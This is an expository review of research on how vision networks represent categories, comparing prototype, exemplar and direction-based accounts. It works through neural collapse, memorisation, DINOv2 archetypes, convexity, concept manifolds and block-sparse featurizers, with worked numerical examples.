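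Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, found much weaker agreement. Across 27 categories, average correlations for vision networks ranged from 0.015 to 0.146. The image side of CLIP, which was also trained on captions, reached 0.265, and the best language model reached 0.429. But Vemuri and colleagues measured typicality by the share of people who named an item when asked to list members of a category in 30 seconds. People may name "robin" often because the word is familiar, and a network trained only on pictures gets no information about that. The measure also applies to kinds of bird, whereas Günther and colleagues asked about individual photographs, and a photograph of a typical bird such as a robin can still be odd.

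The choice of photographs also matters. When Vemuri and colleagues averaged many pictures of each kind of bird, one network's correlation with people was 0.242. With a single random picture of each kind, it ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 over 100 trials. A study with few pictures could therefore, by chance, find good agreement or none.

Other results are more favourable. *Untypical scene exemplars are easier to remember, but harder to categorize* reports that AlexNet features strongly predicted people's ratings of how typical pictures of indoor scenes were. *What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) compared 42 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the networks' most and least central images largely agreed with human judgements. *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* (Durovic, Mur and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to actions, using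 the time people take to categorise them.

The most direct comparison of category structures is by Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*. They returned to data in which people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. They combined five vision transformers, trained in different ways, with three rules:

- A prototype rule, whose score is highest at the category's average.
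- An exemplar rule, whose score is highest where many members lie close together.
- A linear rule, whose score keeps rising in one direction, even beyond the average.

The linear rule is the important addition because it resembles what a classifier's last layer computes. It classified new images best, but prototypes in a network trained on ImageNet classes scored highest at predicting typicality. That model predicted both choices correctly in 15.3% of trials, compared with 5% for guessing and a ceiling of about 33%, set by how well people's choices predict one another's. Its lead over the other models was not consistently significant.

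This was not because the 15 models made the same predictions. When Inbar and Golan generated artificial choices from one model, only that model predicted them up to the ceiling. All 15 therefore seem to fail to capture something about typicality, and the small differences between them are weak grounds for preferring prototypes.

### Neural collapse

Researchers have examined the geometry of a network's last layer to learn how it separates its own classes, which human judgements can't show. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image collections. They continued training long after the networks could classify almost every training image correctly. The activations that feed the last layer then approached a simple arrangement.

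Let h be these activations for one image, μ_c the average of h over the training images of class c, and μ the average of the C class averages. Write m_c = μ_c − μ for the position of a class relative to the centre. The last layer gives class c the score w_c·h + b_c. As training continues, four things happen:

1. **Variation within classes disappears.** For every training image of class c, h approaches μ_c, so the spread within a class becomes negligible compared with the distances between classes.
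2. **The class averages become equally spaced.** All the m_c approach the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). With three classes, they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With ten, the cosine is about −0.11, so the angles are slightly more than 90 degrees.
3. **The weights line up with the averages.** Each w_c approaches a × m_c, where a is the same positive number for every class.
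4. **The classifier picks the nearest average.** The class with the highest score becomes the class whose μ_c is closest to h.

The fourth property follows from the second and third. Measure h from the centre by writing x = h − μ. The squared distance from an image to a class average is then

|h − μ_c|² = |x|² − 2 m_c·x + |m_c|²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because all the m_c have the same length. The nearest average is therefore the one with the largest m_c·x. Since w_c is proportional to m_c, the class with the nearest average also has the highest score, as long as the constants b_c compensate for the position of the centre.

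Suppose the three class averages are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a new image is at (0.3, 0.4). Its dot products with these averages are 0.30, 0.20 and −0.50, and its squared distances from them are 0.65, 0.86 and 2.24. Both calculations put the image in the first class, which has the largest dot product and the smallest distance.

This seems to be the clearest evidence for prototypes in an ordinary classifier. The network received only class names, yet its last layer comes to compare each image with a class average. However, the same geometry makes it impossible to distinguish prototypes from exemplars in that layer. If all n training images of a class lie exactly at μ_c, the exemplar formula gives

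exp(−d(x, μ_c)) + … + exp(−d(x, μ_c)) = n × exp(−d(x, μ_c))

This is the prototype similarity multiplied by n. When the classes are equally large, n cancels and both rules give the same probabilities for every new image.

The first property also removes differences in typicality. A robin and a penguin from the training set would both lie at the average for "bird", so the classifier would score them equally. A classifier that used a definition would also score all members equally, but equal scores don't show that the network has found a set of necessary conditions. It may have learned to map two very different pictures to the same point through different computations.

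### What collapse leaves out

Neural collapse occurs on the training images, but Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it usually does not occur on new images. New images still vary in their distance from the class averages, so they can still show a typicality gradient. Hui and colleagues also found that longer training sometimes made the last layer's features less useful for a new task, as we would expect if collapse removes information that the task needs.

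Earlier layers collapse less. Hui and colleagues found preliminary signs that collapse happens gradually, with classes becoming more compact from layer to layer. We can therefore infer little from a nearest-average description of the last layer about the earlier units for curves, wheels or fur, which are the ones researchers usually try to label.

Even the last layer keeps some structure within classes. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five merged labels. Each pair appeared to collapse to one point, but when they clustered the small differences that remained, they recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on new images. If cats and trucks shared a label, their average would describe neither, and two prototypes would summarise the class better than one.

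The regular arrangement also depends on each class having about the same number of training images. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) showed that when some classes are much larger than others, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together. Beyond a certain imbalance, these vectors can become identical, and the last layer then can't distinguish the small classes from one another.

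### Categories or training objective?

Collapse might reveal something about categories such as "bird", or it might result from how people train classifiers. The usual training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss depends on the image only through h. If the network is flexible enough to place each training image at any position, and training limits the size of h and of the weights, then the same position is best for all images with the same label. The loss doesn't reward the network for separating penguins from robins when both are labelled "bird".

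Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) turned this argument into a proof in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*. They treated the activations as free variables that training could set directly, and showed that every optimal solution has the collapsed arrangement. The proof doesn't depend on what the images show. They also found collapse in sufficiently large networks trained on images with random labels. A class of randomly chosen pictures has no typical member, so collapse can't be evidence that a category has a natural prototype.

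A classifier can represent a class by an average even if its training objective forced it to, so the objection doesn't make the nearest-average description of the last layer false. But if the objective forced it, the network's having a prototype of a bird doesn't show that birds themselves are organised around a prototype, or that the network's concepts resemble human ones.

It also applies to the studies of human choices. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that their network had learned to separate birds from planes with a simple boundary, so its activations should favour prototype models. They reply that people often disagree with the labels the network learned, so predicting human choices is not trivial. They also regard the result as proof that simple boundaries suffice in some representations. In the later study, they add that prototype models also matched exemplar models when both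 used raw pixels or a hand-designed description of edges, neither of which comes from training on labels. This is only a partial answer, because both models predicted human choices poorly from those features, so the tie doesn't show that either is right.

A more direct test is to change the last layer. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, replaced it with a comparison between the activations and one or more learned centres per class, then trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 labels. With one centre per class, this is a prototype model. With 5,000, as many as there are training images in a class, it is an exemplar model, although training can move the centres away from the images they start from. The table gives average results for one type of network. The last column measures how far its probabilities were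 from the distribution of human choices, so lower is better:

| Last layer | Centres per class | Correct | Error against human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | none | 92.3% | 0.78 |
| Prototype | 1 | 92.3% | 0.55 |
| Mixture | an intermediate number | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| Exemplar | 5,000 | 92.1% | 0.57 |

Singh and colleagues varied the number of centres per class and found that about ten fitted human data best, while about 25 gave the highest accuracy. They conclude that something between prototypes and exemplars may best describe natural categories.

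The first two rows should be read with caution, though, because a prototype layer with one centre per class and squared distance is equivalent to a linear layer, as with linear probes. The ordinary linear layer could therefore have learned the same rule, yet its error against human choices was much higher. The improvement must come from how the constraint affects training, not from a comparison that the ordinary layer can't perform. The mixture layer, by contrast, has several centres per class, which allow curved boundaries and separate clusters. Its advantage over the single prototype, in this type of network, is better evidence that one average per class is too few.

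### Memory of rare cases

Retraining a network without a particular image shows how much the network depends on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of training image i, with picture x_i and label y_i, as

mem(i) = P(correct on x_i when i is in the training set) − P(correct on x_i when i is left out)

The probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as the initial weights. An ordinary photograph of a robin scores near 0, because the network can classify it after training on photographs of other robins. A picture that the network classifies correctly only if it was trained on that picture scores near 1.

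Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and used the same networks to estimate every score, because leaving out each of a million images in turn would take far too long. With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 include a given image and 600 do not. If 1,260 of the 1,400 classify it correctly (90%), but only 60 of the 600 do (10%), its score is the difference, 0.8.

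Feldman and Zhang removed all images above a given memorisation score from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy on new images fell, often by at least as much as when they removed the same number of images at random. The highly memorised images had therefore helped the networks classify new ones, even though many were atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

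To find out how, Feldman and Zhang used the same kind of subtraction to measure the influence of each memorised image on each test image. They found many pairs in which a single training image made a large difference to how networks classified a single test image of the same class. The two images usually looked very alike. Feldman and Zhang attribute this to a long tail of rare types within categories, some with only one example in the training set. For those types, a network has only the memorised example to help it classify another image.

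This is the pattern that the exemplar account predicts. Suppose category A has 99 members at 0 and one odd member at 10, while category B has 100 members at 4. A new item is at 9.5. With the formulas and a sensitivity of 1, the probability of A is:

| Rule | With the odd member | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Exemplar | 0.60 | 0.018 |

Including the odd member changes the exemplar rule's answer but barely affects the prototype rule, because it moves A's average only from 0 to 0.1. A network that represented a class only by one average in a fixed space could not show the large influence of single images that Feldman and Zhang found.

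However, an image can influence training without being stored for later comparison. Removing it changes the weights, and even a classifier with a flat boundary can depend heavily on one unusual example near that boundary. Memorisation is also consistent with several prototypes per class, since the average of a rare type with only one member is that member. It does rule out a single average fixed in advance.

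Memorisation is also compatible with neural collapse, because a network has to learn something specific to an odd training image to place it at its class average. Feldman and Zhang found that retraining only the last layer, on top of fixed activations, reproduced little of the memorisation, so most of it must occur in earlier layers. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) traces it to small numbers of units spread over many layers. A classifier can therefore choose the nearest class average at the end and still depend on individual training images to place an unusual picture.

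Psychologists also find it hard to separate prototypes from remembered examples. *How do we generalize?* (2021) notes that someone who passes a new dog sees it from several slightly different angles, so the memory of that dog may summarise many images. It would then be both an exemplar of the category "dog" and something like a prototype of those views. The review also cites evidence that the brain can form both kinds of representation in parallel during learning.

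### Buckner on abstraction and particular examples

Buckner (2018) argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that convolutional networks help with an old philosophical problem about how general ideas relate to particular examples. John Locke held that people form the general idea of a triangle by abstracting from the triangles they have seen. This idea would have to cover triangles with equal and unequal sides without being either. George Berkeley objected that nobody can form such an idea, and that we instead let one particular triangle stand for the rest. Locke's general idea resembles a summary of the category, while Berkeley's account relies on an example, though neither philosopher explained much about how the mind moves between the general and the particular.

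Buckner's answer is a process he calls transformational abstraction:

1. A network starts with a particular picture, including details that don't matter to the category, such as position, size and lighting.
2. Convolutional layers detect local patterns and combine them into more complex ones.
3. Nonlinear steps and pooling, which can keep only the strongest response in a small area, let slightly different versions of a pattern produce the same output.
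4. After many repetitions, pictures that differ only in irrelevant ways have similar activations.

The result is general because it tolerates these differences, but the network reaches it by transforming particular pictures. No step requires an image of a triangle that is neither equal-sided nor unequal-sided. Buckner adds that a system could also work in reverse, starting with an abstract representation and filling in a position, size and lighting to produce a particular example. On this view, abstractions and examples are stages of one process, so we don't have to choose between them.

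The results on collapse and memorisation partly support this, since they suggest that one network can have compact classes in its last layer and still depend on individual images in earlier layers. Yang and colleagues also recovered differences within classes after apparent collapse, which shows that late activations retain some differences between images of the same class.

But a classifier usually runs in only one direction. Pooling discards details, and collapse brings different training images almost to the same point, so recovering a particular example would require a separate network or search procedure to supply what was lost. Buckner can reply that the argument concerns what this kind of processing makes possible, and that networks which generate images run the process in reverse. In that case, the reconciliation depends on the larger system, not on the classifier alone.

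The abstraction may also be too narrow for the philosophical problem. Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016), in *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, tested five early networks on atypical pictures that people could categorise. The networks misclassified 75–78% of them, compared with 44–52% of new pictures that looked typical. Saleh and colleagues attribute this to training that emphasises boundaries between classes over what the members of each class have in common. The figures are weak evidence about current networks, but they show that tolerance for changes in position and lighting doesn't automatically extend to a strangely shaped chair. Buckner's process explains how a network can ignore differences that were common in its training images, but the network may have only a few remembered pictures to rely on when a kind of difference was rare.

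## DINOv2: features as directions or as mixtures of landmark points

The geometry of a classifier's last layer depends heavily on its labels, but DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large collection of images. People use its activations to classify pictures, outline objects and estimate depth. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied in detail what DINOv2 encodes. They began by treating features as directions in activation space and ended by suggesting that concepts are points and regions instead.

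### A dictionary of 32,000 directions

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture by a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates the tokens, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The version that Fel and colleagues studied has 261 tokens per picture, each with 768 numbers. Of these tokens, 256 represent patches in a 16 by 16 grid. The other five, one classification token and four "register" tokens, handle information about the whole picture.

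Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

token ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_32000 d_32000

Each d is a dictionary entry, a direction in activation space. Each z is a latent, the non-negative strength of that entry. Only 8 of the 32,000 latents are active for each token. After training on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, the sums accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the tokens. To get similar dictionaries from repeated runs, Fel and colleagues also required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. They approximated the set of real activations with 128,000 cluster averages.

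They then looked at which entries matter for a task. If a linear classifier has weights w for the class "rabbit", its score splits into one contribution per entry:

importance of entry i = (average of z_i) × (d_i · w)

Classification used latents from all over the dictionary. For outlining objects, the 50 most important latents were all active along contours. For depth, the important latents fell into three families, which responded to converging lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse texture. Hundreds of other latents were active only on register tokens, and the ones Fel and colleagues inspected responded to things like lighting, motion blur and artistic style. Methods that match labels to regions of a picture, such as Network Dissection, have no region to match with these latents.

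### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents was active over much of the picture but not on the animal. It became inactive when the animal was removed, so it was not just detecting background. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" concepts. To find which parts of a picture drive such a latent, they ran the network on 8,000 randomly masked copies of the picture and, for each area, averaged the latent's activation over the copies where that area stayed visible. The animal had the most effect on the activation, even though the latent was active only outside it.

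Any one-word label captures only part of what such a feature responds to. Suppose a rabbit covers 60 of the 256 patches, grass fills the rest, and the latent is active on all of the grass. Network Dissection compares regions, so in this picture it would give an IoU of 0 for "rabbit" and 1 for "grass". INVERT ranks whole images, so it would score "rabbit" higher, because pictures of grass without rabbits don't activate the latent.

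The formula "there is a rabbit in the picture AND this patch does not show it" describes the latent better. It looks like a definition with two necessary conditions, and the evidence for it is more direct than for most formulas, since the latent is inactive when either condition fails. But these tests don't show whether the conditions are strict. A half-hidden rabbit might produce half the response, as a similarity rule would predict, and Fel and colleagues describe the logic as fuzzy.

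Prototypes and exemplars can explain at most the first condition. The active patches may show grass, carpet or snow, so they needn't resemble an average patch or a remembered one. They share a relation to an object elsewhere in the picture, which the network could recognise as a rabbit using a definition, a prototype or exemplars.

The second condition may also come from the autoencoder rather than from DINOv2. Only eight latents can be active per token, so on the rabbit itself, latents for ears, fur and eyes might take all eight places and leave none for a general latent meaning "this picture contains a rabbit". In that case DINOv2 would have no feature that involves a negation. One could test this by measuring how strongly the rabbit's tokens point in the direction of the Elsewhere entry before the autoencoder selects its eight latents.

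Fel and colleagues suggest that Elsewhere features are useful because the classifier averages over all patches. If background patches carry evidence of a rabbit, the classifier can still use that evidence when something hides part of the animal. This explains why a classifier would use such a feature, but not why DINOv2 learned it, since DINOv2 was not trained to classify.

### Opposed pairs and clusters

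The Linear Representation Hypothesis is a precise version of the idea that features are directions. It holds that a layer has many more features than dimensions, that each activation combines only a few of them, and that their directions are nearly at right angles, so they hardly interfere with one another. Fel and colleagues calculated how close to right angles the directions in a dictionary of 32,000 features could be. In 768 dimensions, they could arrange the directions so that every pair had a cosine within about 0.066 of zero, which means an angle between 86 and 94 degrees.

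The entries found in DINOv2 are much less evenly spread. Some form tight clusters. A few pairs point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine close to −1, and many of these pairs have opposite meanings, such as "left" and "right" or "white shirt" and "black shirt".

The opposed pairs are weaker evidence against directions than they seem. Because latents can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two entries to cover both ends of one axis. If we count axes instead of entries, each pair is a single direction and no longer conflicts with the idea that features are directions. The labels would have to change, because "white shirt" and "black shirt" would then be two ends of one feature.

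The clusters are harder to explain away. How often two entries are active together correlated only weakly (0.28) with how similar their directions are, so co-activation seems to explain little of the clustering. Fel and colleagues mention a more mundane possibility: tokens vary much more in some directions than in others, and a dictionary that minimises error will put more entries there. Their requirement that entries be averages of real activations probably adds to the effect.

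Fel and colleagues also looked at the tokens without any dictionary. Within one picture, the tokens lie on a smooth set with few dimensions, and neighbouring parts of an object have similar tokens. Position in the picture doesn't account for the smoothness, which remained after they removed all information about position. They took the smoothness as a sign that tokens lie between a limited number of landmark points.

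### Conceptual spaces

This idea draws on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as regions in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight or temperature. An individual object is a point in such a space. His main hypothesis is that natural concepts occupy convex regions, which means, for example, that if two shades are red, every shade on the straight line between them is red too.

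According to *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023), natural concepts in this sense are those that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction. Convexity would make them easier to learn, because someone who has seen two members can also classify everything between them.

Assigning each point to its nearest prototype always produces convex regions, because the boundary between any two prototypes is flat and each prototype's region lies entirely on one side of its boundary with every other prototype.

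However, some definitions, such as "heavier than 5 kg and shorter than 1 metre", also produce convex regions. Tětková and colleagues note that joining two convex concepts with AND gives another convex concept, while joining them with OR may not. A convex region is therefore evidence against a disjunction such as "cat OR car" and against an exemplar rule whose region has gaps, but it is consistent with either a prototype or a list of necessary conditions.

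### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, each of which lies in its own convex region. They call the landmarks that bound these regions archetypes. An archetype is a point, often an extreme one, such that other points can be written as weighted averages of it and other archetypes. The hypothesis sorts the archetypes into groups and makes two claims:

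- An activation draws on only a few groups. From each of them it takes a weighted average of the archetypes, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
- The activation is the sum of these averages. The set of all possible activations is therefore the Minkowski sum of the groups' regions, which means every point one can get by taking a point from each region and adding them.

In the paper's example, the token for an image patch showing part of a rabbit might combine three mixtures: one from an "animal" group that is mostly rabbit, one of left, centre and right, and one of foreground and background.

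In a two-dimensional example, the animal archetypes are rabbit at (4, 0) and cat at (0, 4), and the depth archetypes are near at (0, 2) and far at (2, 0). For a patch that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter cat, the animal mixture contributes (3, 1). If the patch is halfway between near and far, depth contributes (1, 1). The activation is the sum, (4, 2).

But a patch that is entirely rabbit and entirely near has the activation (4, 0) + (0, 2), which is also (4, 2). So we can't work out which mixture produced the activation, even if we know the archetypes. Extra dimensions could remove this ambiguity, but Fel and colleagues prove that the groups are generally not unique either. For example, a line of length 6 could be one group whose two archetypes are 6 apart, or the sum of two groups, each with two archetypes 3 apart. They conclude that a method can't recover the true groups from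 only one layer's activations without further assumptions. It would have to use information from earlier layers, such as the attention weights.

If concepts are directions, a label applies more strongly the further an activation extends along the direction. If the landmark hypothesis is right, a label such as "rabbit" instead belongs to a point or a small region, and it applies more strongly the closer an activation is to it.

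### From attention heads to sums of regions

Fel and colleagues also argue that the architecture of a transformer naturally produces this geometry. Transformers exchange information between tokens through attention heads, and the argument follows what these heads compute:

1. For each token, a head gives every token j a weight α_j. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
2. The head outputs y = α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + …, where v_j is a vector computed from token j. Since y is a weighted average, it lies in the convex region whose corners are among the v_j.
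3. The network then multiplies y by a fixed matrix W. A weighted average of points becomes the same weighted average of the transformed points, W y = α_1 W v_1 + α_2 W v_2 + …, so the result still lies in a convex region. Adding a constant vector doesn't change this, because the weights add up to 1.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. The total is a sum of points from several convex regions, which is a point in their Minkowski sum.

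Each step is correct, but the conclusion is weaker than the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across pictures, such as a single "rabbit" point, but the vectors v_j come from the picture being processed, so the corners differ from one picture to the next. It also requires that only a few groups be active at a time, whereas every head adds something to every token. Transformers also have other parts, including nonlinear layers between the attention layers, and Fel and colleagues note that the usual normalisation steps do not have the simple form that step 3 requires.

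The same argument would hold for a transformer with random weights, so it shows that attention can produce sums of convex regions, but not that the corners of those regions correspond to rabbits or cats.

### How strong the evidence is

Fel and colleagues report three observations from DINOv2's last layer and call them "compatible evidence, not proof", because other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

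In the first test, the researchers compared two kinds of path between tokens. Straight lines soon left the area where real tokens lie, while paths through chains of neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The researchers take this as support for the Minkowski sum. But a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. They answer that different pictures use different groups, so the whole set is a union of such sums, which need not be convex. That is consistent, but a curved surface with no archetypes would give the same result. The chains also had to stay near real tokens because they were made of them.

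The second observation comes from archetypal analysis, a method from the 1990s. It approximates every data point by a weighted average of a few archetypes, which must themselves be weighted averages of data points. With only 10 archetypes per picture, it reconstructed tokens about as well as the sparse autoencoder did with its dictionary of 32,000 entries. Fel and colleagues find this striking because the constraints are so much stricter. But the 10 archetypes are used for only one picture, while the same dictionary is used for all of them. Since the tokens of a single picture vary in few dimensions, many methods with about ten adjustable points might do well. Finding that the same archetypes recur in different pictures would be much better evidence.

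Finally, some archetypes tended to be used together, and sorting them by cluster revealed distinct blocks, as the hypothesis predicts if archetypes come in groups. But sorting a table by cluster tends to produce blocks anyway, so a comparison with shuffled data would help show whether the pattern is meaningful.

### Archetypes and prototypes

Fel and colleagues say that archetypes play the role of Gärdenfors's prototypes, which they describe as focal and often extreme points. Psychologists, however, use "prototype" to mean a point in the middle of a category, and an archetype lies at a corner. The archetype for "rabbit" might resemble a caricature, more rabbit-like than any ordinary rabbit.

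The difference can be measured. Suppose that activations vary along one line from a fox archetype at 0 to a rabbit archetype at 10, and that photographs of rabbits have an average of 7. The table shows how strongly "rabbit" would apply at three points:

| If "rabbit" is | At 7 | At 10 | At 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction (score = position) | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| A prototype (score = exp(−distance from 7)) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
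| An archetype (score = exp(−distance from 10)) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Steering, or pushing activations towards a concept and observing the effect, could in principle distinguish these cases. Fel and colleagues suggest that archetypes may explain why the effect of steering often levels off or reverses when researchers push too far. But pushing activations well outside their normal range could disrupt a network whatever structure its concepts have. A better test would be whether the effect peaks closer to the average rabbit or to an extreme one.

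### Prototypes in the training objective

DINOv2's training gives another reason to expect landmarks. The network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network. Both networks compare their image features with 128,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, and turn the results into probabilities. One part of the training objective does this for whole images and another for hidden patches, each with its own 128,000 prototypes. These prototypes are separate from the 128,000 cluster averages that Fel and colleagues used to build their dictionary. A further term encourages the network to spread its outputs evenly.

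Fel and colleagues cite this in support of their hypothesis, since it would lead to tokens that mix several landmarks. But it also means we can conclude less from finding such tokens. If DINOv2 was trained to describe every picture as a mixture of learned prototypes, signs of mixing in its last layer are not surprising. As with neural collapse, the structure may come from the training objective and not from how rabbits or colours are organised.

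The objection has limits. Training doesn't directly place landmarks among the tokens, because a small nonlinear network separates the tokens from the prototypes. Nobody chose what the prototypes should represent either, so if one came to represent rabbits, we would still learn something about the pictures. Repeating the analysis on a vision transformer trained without prototypes would show how much the results depend on the training objective.

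### Testing convexity directly

Tětková and colleagues used two scores to test whether classes form convex regions in networks. For the Euclidean score, they took the activations of two images that the network assigned to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. They then fed each point through the remaining layers. The pair's score was the fraction of points that the network still assigned to that class.

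The graph score allows for curved regions. Each activation is connected to its ten nearest neighbours, and the score is the share of points on the shortest path between two members of a class that also belong to that class. A crescent-shaped region could score low on the first measure and high on this one.

For images, they tested data2vec on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Data2vec is a vision transformer that also learned without labels but has no vocabulary of prototypes. They also tested networks for sound, text, movement and pictures of blood cells. Convexity was far above chance in all of them. With random labels, the graph score would be about 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.001 for ImageNet. Convexity generally increased when they trained the networks further on the labels. The study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, called convexity "surprisingly common" in *Peeking inside AI brains*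 (Jensen, 2025), a university article about the version published in *Nature Communications*.

Tětková and colleagues prove that part of this result is unavoidable, because a linear classifier always produces convex regions in the last layer. The earlier layers are more informative, but even there the results concern classes such as "rabbit", as a linear classifier assigns them, rather than the thousands of smaller features in a dictionary.

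The two studies' results for straight lines are compatible. A point between the activations of two rabbit pictures can be unlike any real activation, as in DINOv2, and still be classified as a rabbit, as in data2vec. Convexity in this sense describes how the network divides its activation space, including regions that contain no picture's activation.

If convex concepts are easier to learn, classes that are more convex before the additional training should be easier to recognise after it. Tětková and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score. They call the association strong, but it accounts for only 5–6% of the variation between classes. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also reports that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the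 networks agree with human behaviour.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts seem to be curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, rather than directions or filled regions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. It found that a model's activations for such a concept lie on a manifold. Moving the activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly. The tests used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the results may not carry over to vision.

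Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis, directions carry meaning, but on a manifold the distances between points matter too, because nearby points have similar meanings. Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray, their model reduces to the Linear Representation Hypothesis. The sum is again a Minkowski sum, but its parts need not be convex.

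Suppose, for example, that the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle. Their average is the centre, which doesn't represent any day, so a prototype rule would give all seven days the same score and the centre the highest score. Under the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, the days would be archetypes and activations could lie anywhere inside the circle, including at the centre, whereas under the manifold account they would lie only on the circle. Researchers could compare the two by checking whether real activations fill the inside. The fact that straight lines soon leave the data in DINOv2 fits curved manifolds at least as well as it fits convex mixtures.

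Sparse autoencoders tend to break such manifolds into pieces. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found many partly overlapping latents that each covered a stretch of a curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the temperature manifold, where one latent was labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the opposite end, had a label about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate for their part of the curve, but you can't tell from either that the latents belong to a single scale. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents are active together and which exclude each other. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, since latents on the same manifold can point in quite different directions.

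### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the autoencoder to look for groups of directions. Their Block-Sparse Featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of, say, three directions each and allow only a few blocks to be active at once. An active block can combine its directions in any amounts, including negative ones. The overall size of a block's activation shows how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates show which variety of the concept it is. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, give the example of trees, which can be saplings or redwoods, green or bare, birches or pines.

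On artificial data made by adding up known manifolds, a block recovered 93–97% of the variance of its manifold, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data had exactly the structure the method assumes, so this result shows that the method works under that assumption but doesn't establish that real networks have the same structure.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe a real activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one block number identifies several directions. Specifying two active blocks out of 1,000, each with three directions, takes about 19 bits, while specifying six active directions out of 3,000 takes about 60. But blocks also add bits, because the description must include every extra coordinate. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions and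 beat single directions at every dictionary size tested.

Fel, Kowal and Byun also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. Their measure, stable rank, is a block's total variation divided by the variation along its largest axis. A block with variation of 4, 3 and 1 along three axes has a stable rank of 8/4 = 2, and a block that used only one direction would have a stable rank of 1. Even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, their average stable rank levelled off at about 3. They conclude that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional, but they do not consider this a final answer.

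This is good evidence that single directions are too narrow a format for DINOv3, but it doesn't specifically support archetypes, because a block has no corners and the method doesn't require its activations to be weighted averages of landmarks. It's also unclear whether each block is one concept. One block in DINOv3 runs smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, which could be a single concept with no everyday English name or two concepts that the method grouped because they look alike. Several of the same researchers worked on the archetypes, the manifolds and the blocks, so the three lines of work don't independently confirm one another.

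Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1. A single block covered all the angles that the individual units divide between them, and its activation traced a closed loop as a drawn curve rotated through a full turn. About 59% of the variation completed one cycle per turn. Another 18% completed two, so that part was the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. This would explain why some families of curve units respond to both, and perhaps also the weaker second peak researchers had noticed in an earlier layer.

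The loop changes how we should read the earlier results on these units. A single unit behaves as if it had a prototype, but the block has no central case, because the average over all angles lies inside the loop and doesn't correspond to any particular curve. The prototype account therefore fits well if a single unit carries the concept, which is then "curve at this angle". If the block carries it, the concept is "curve", and angle is one of the ways its members differ.
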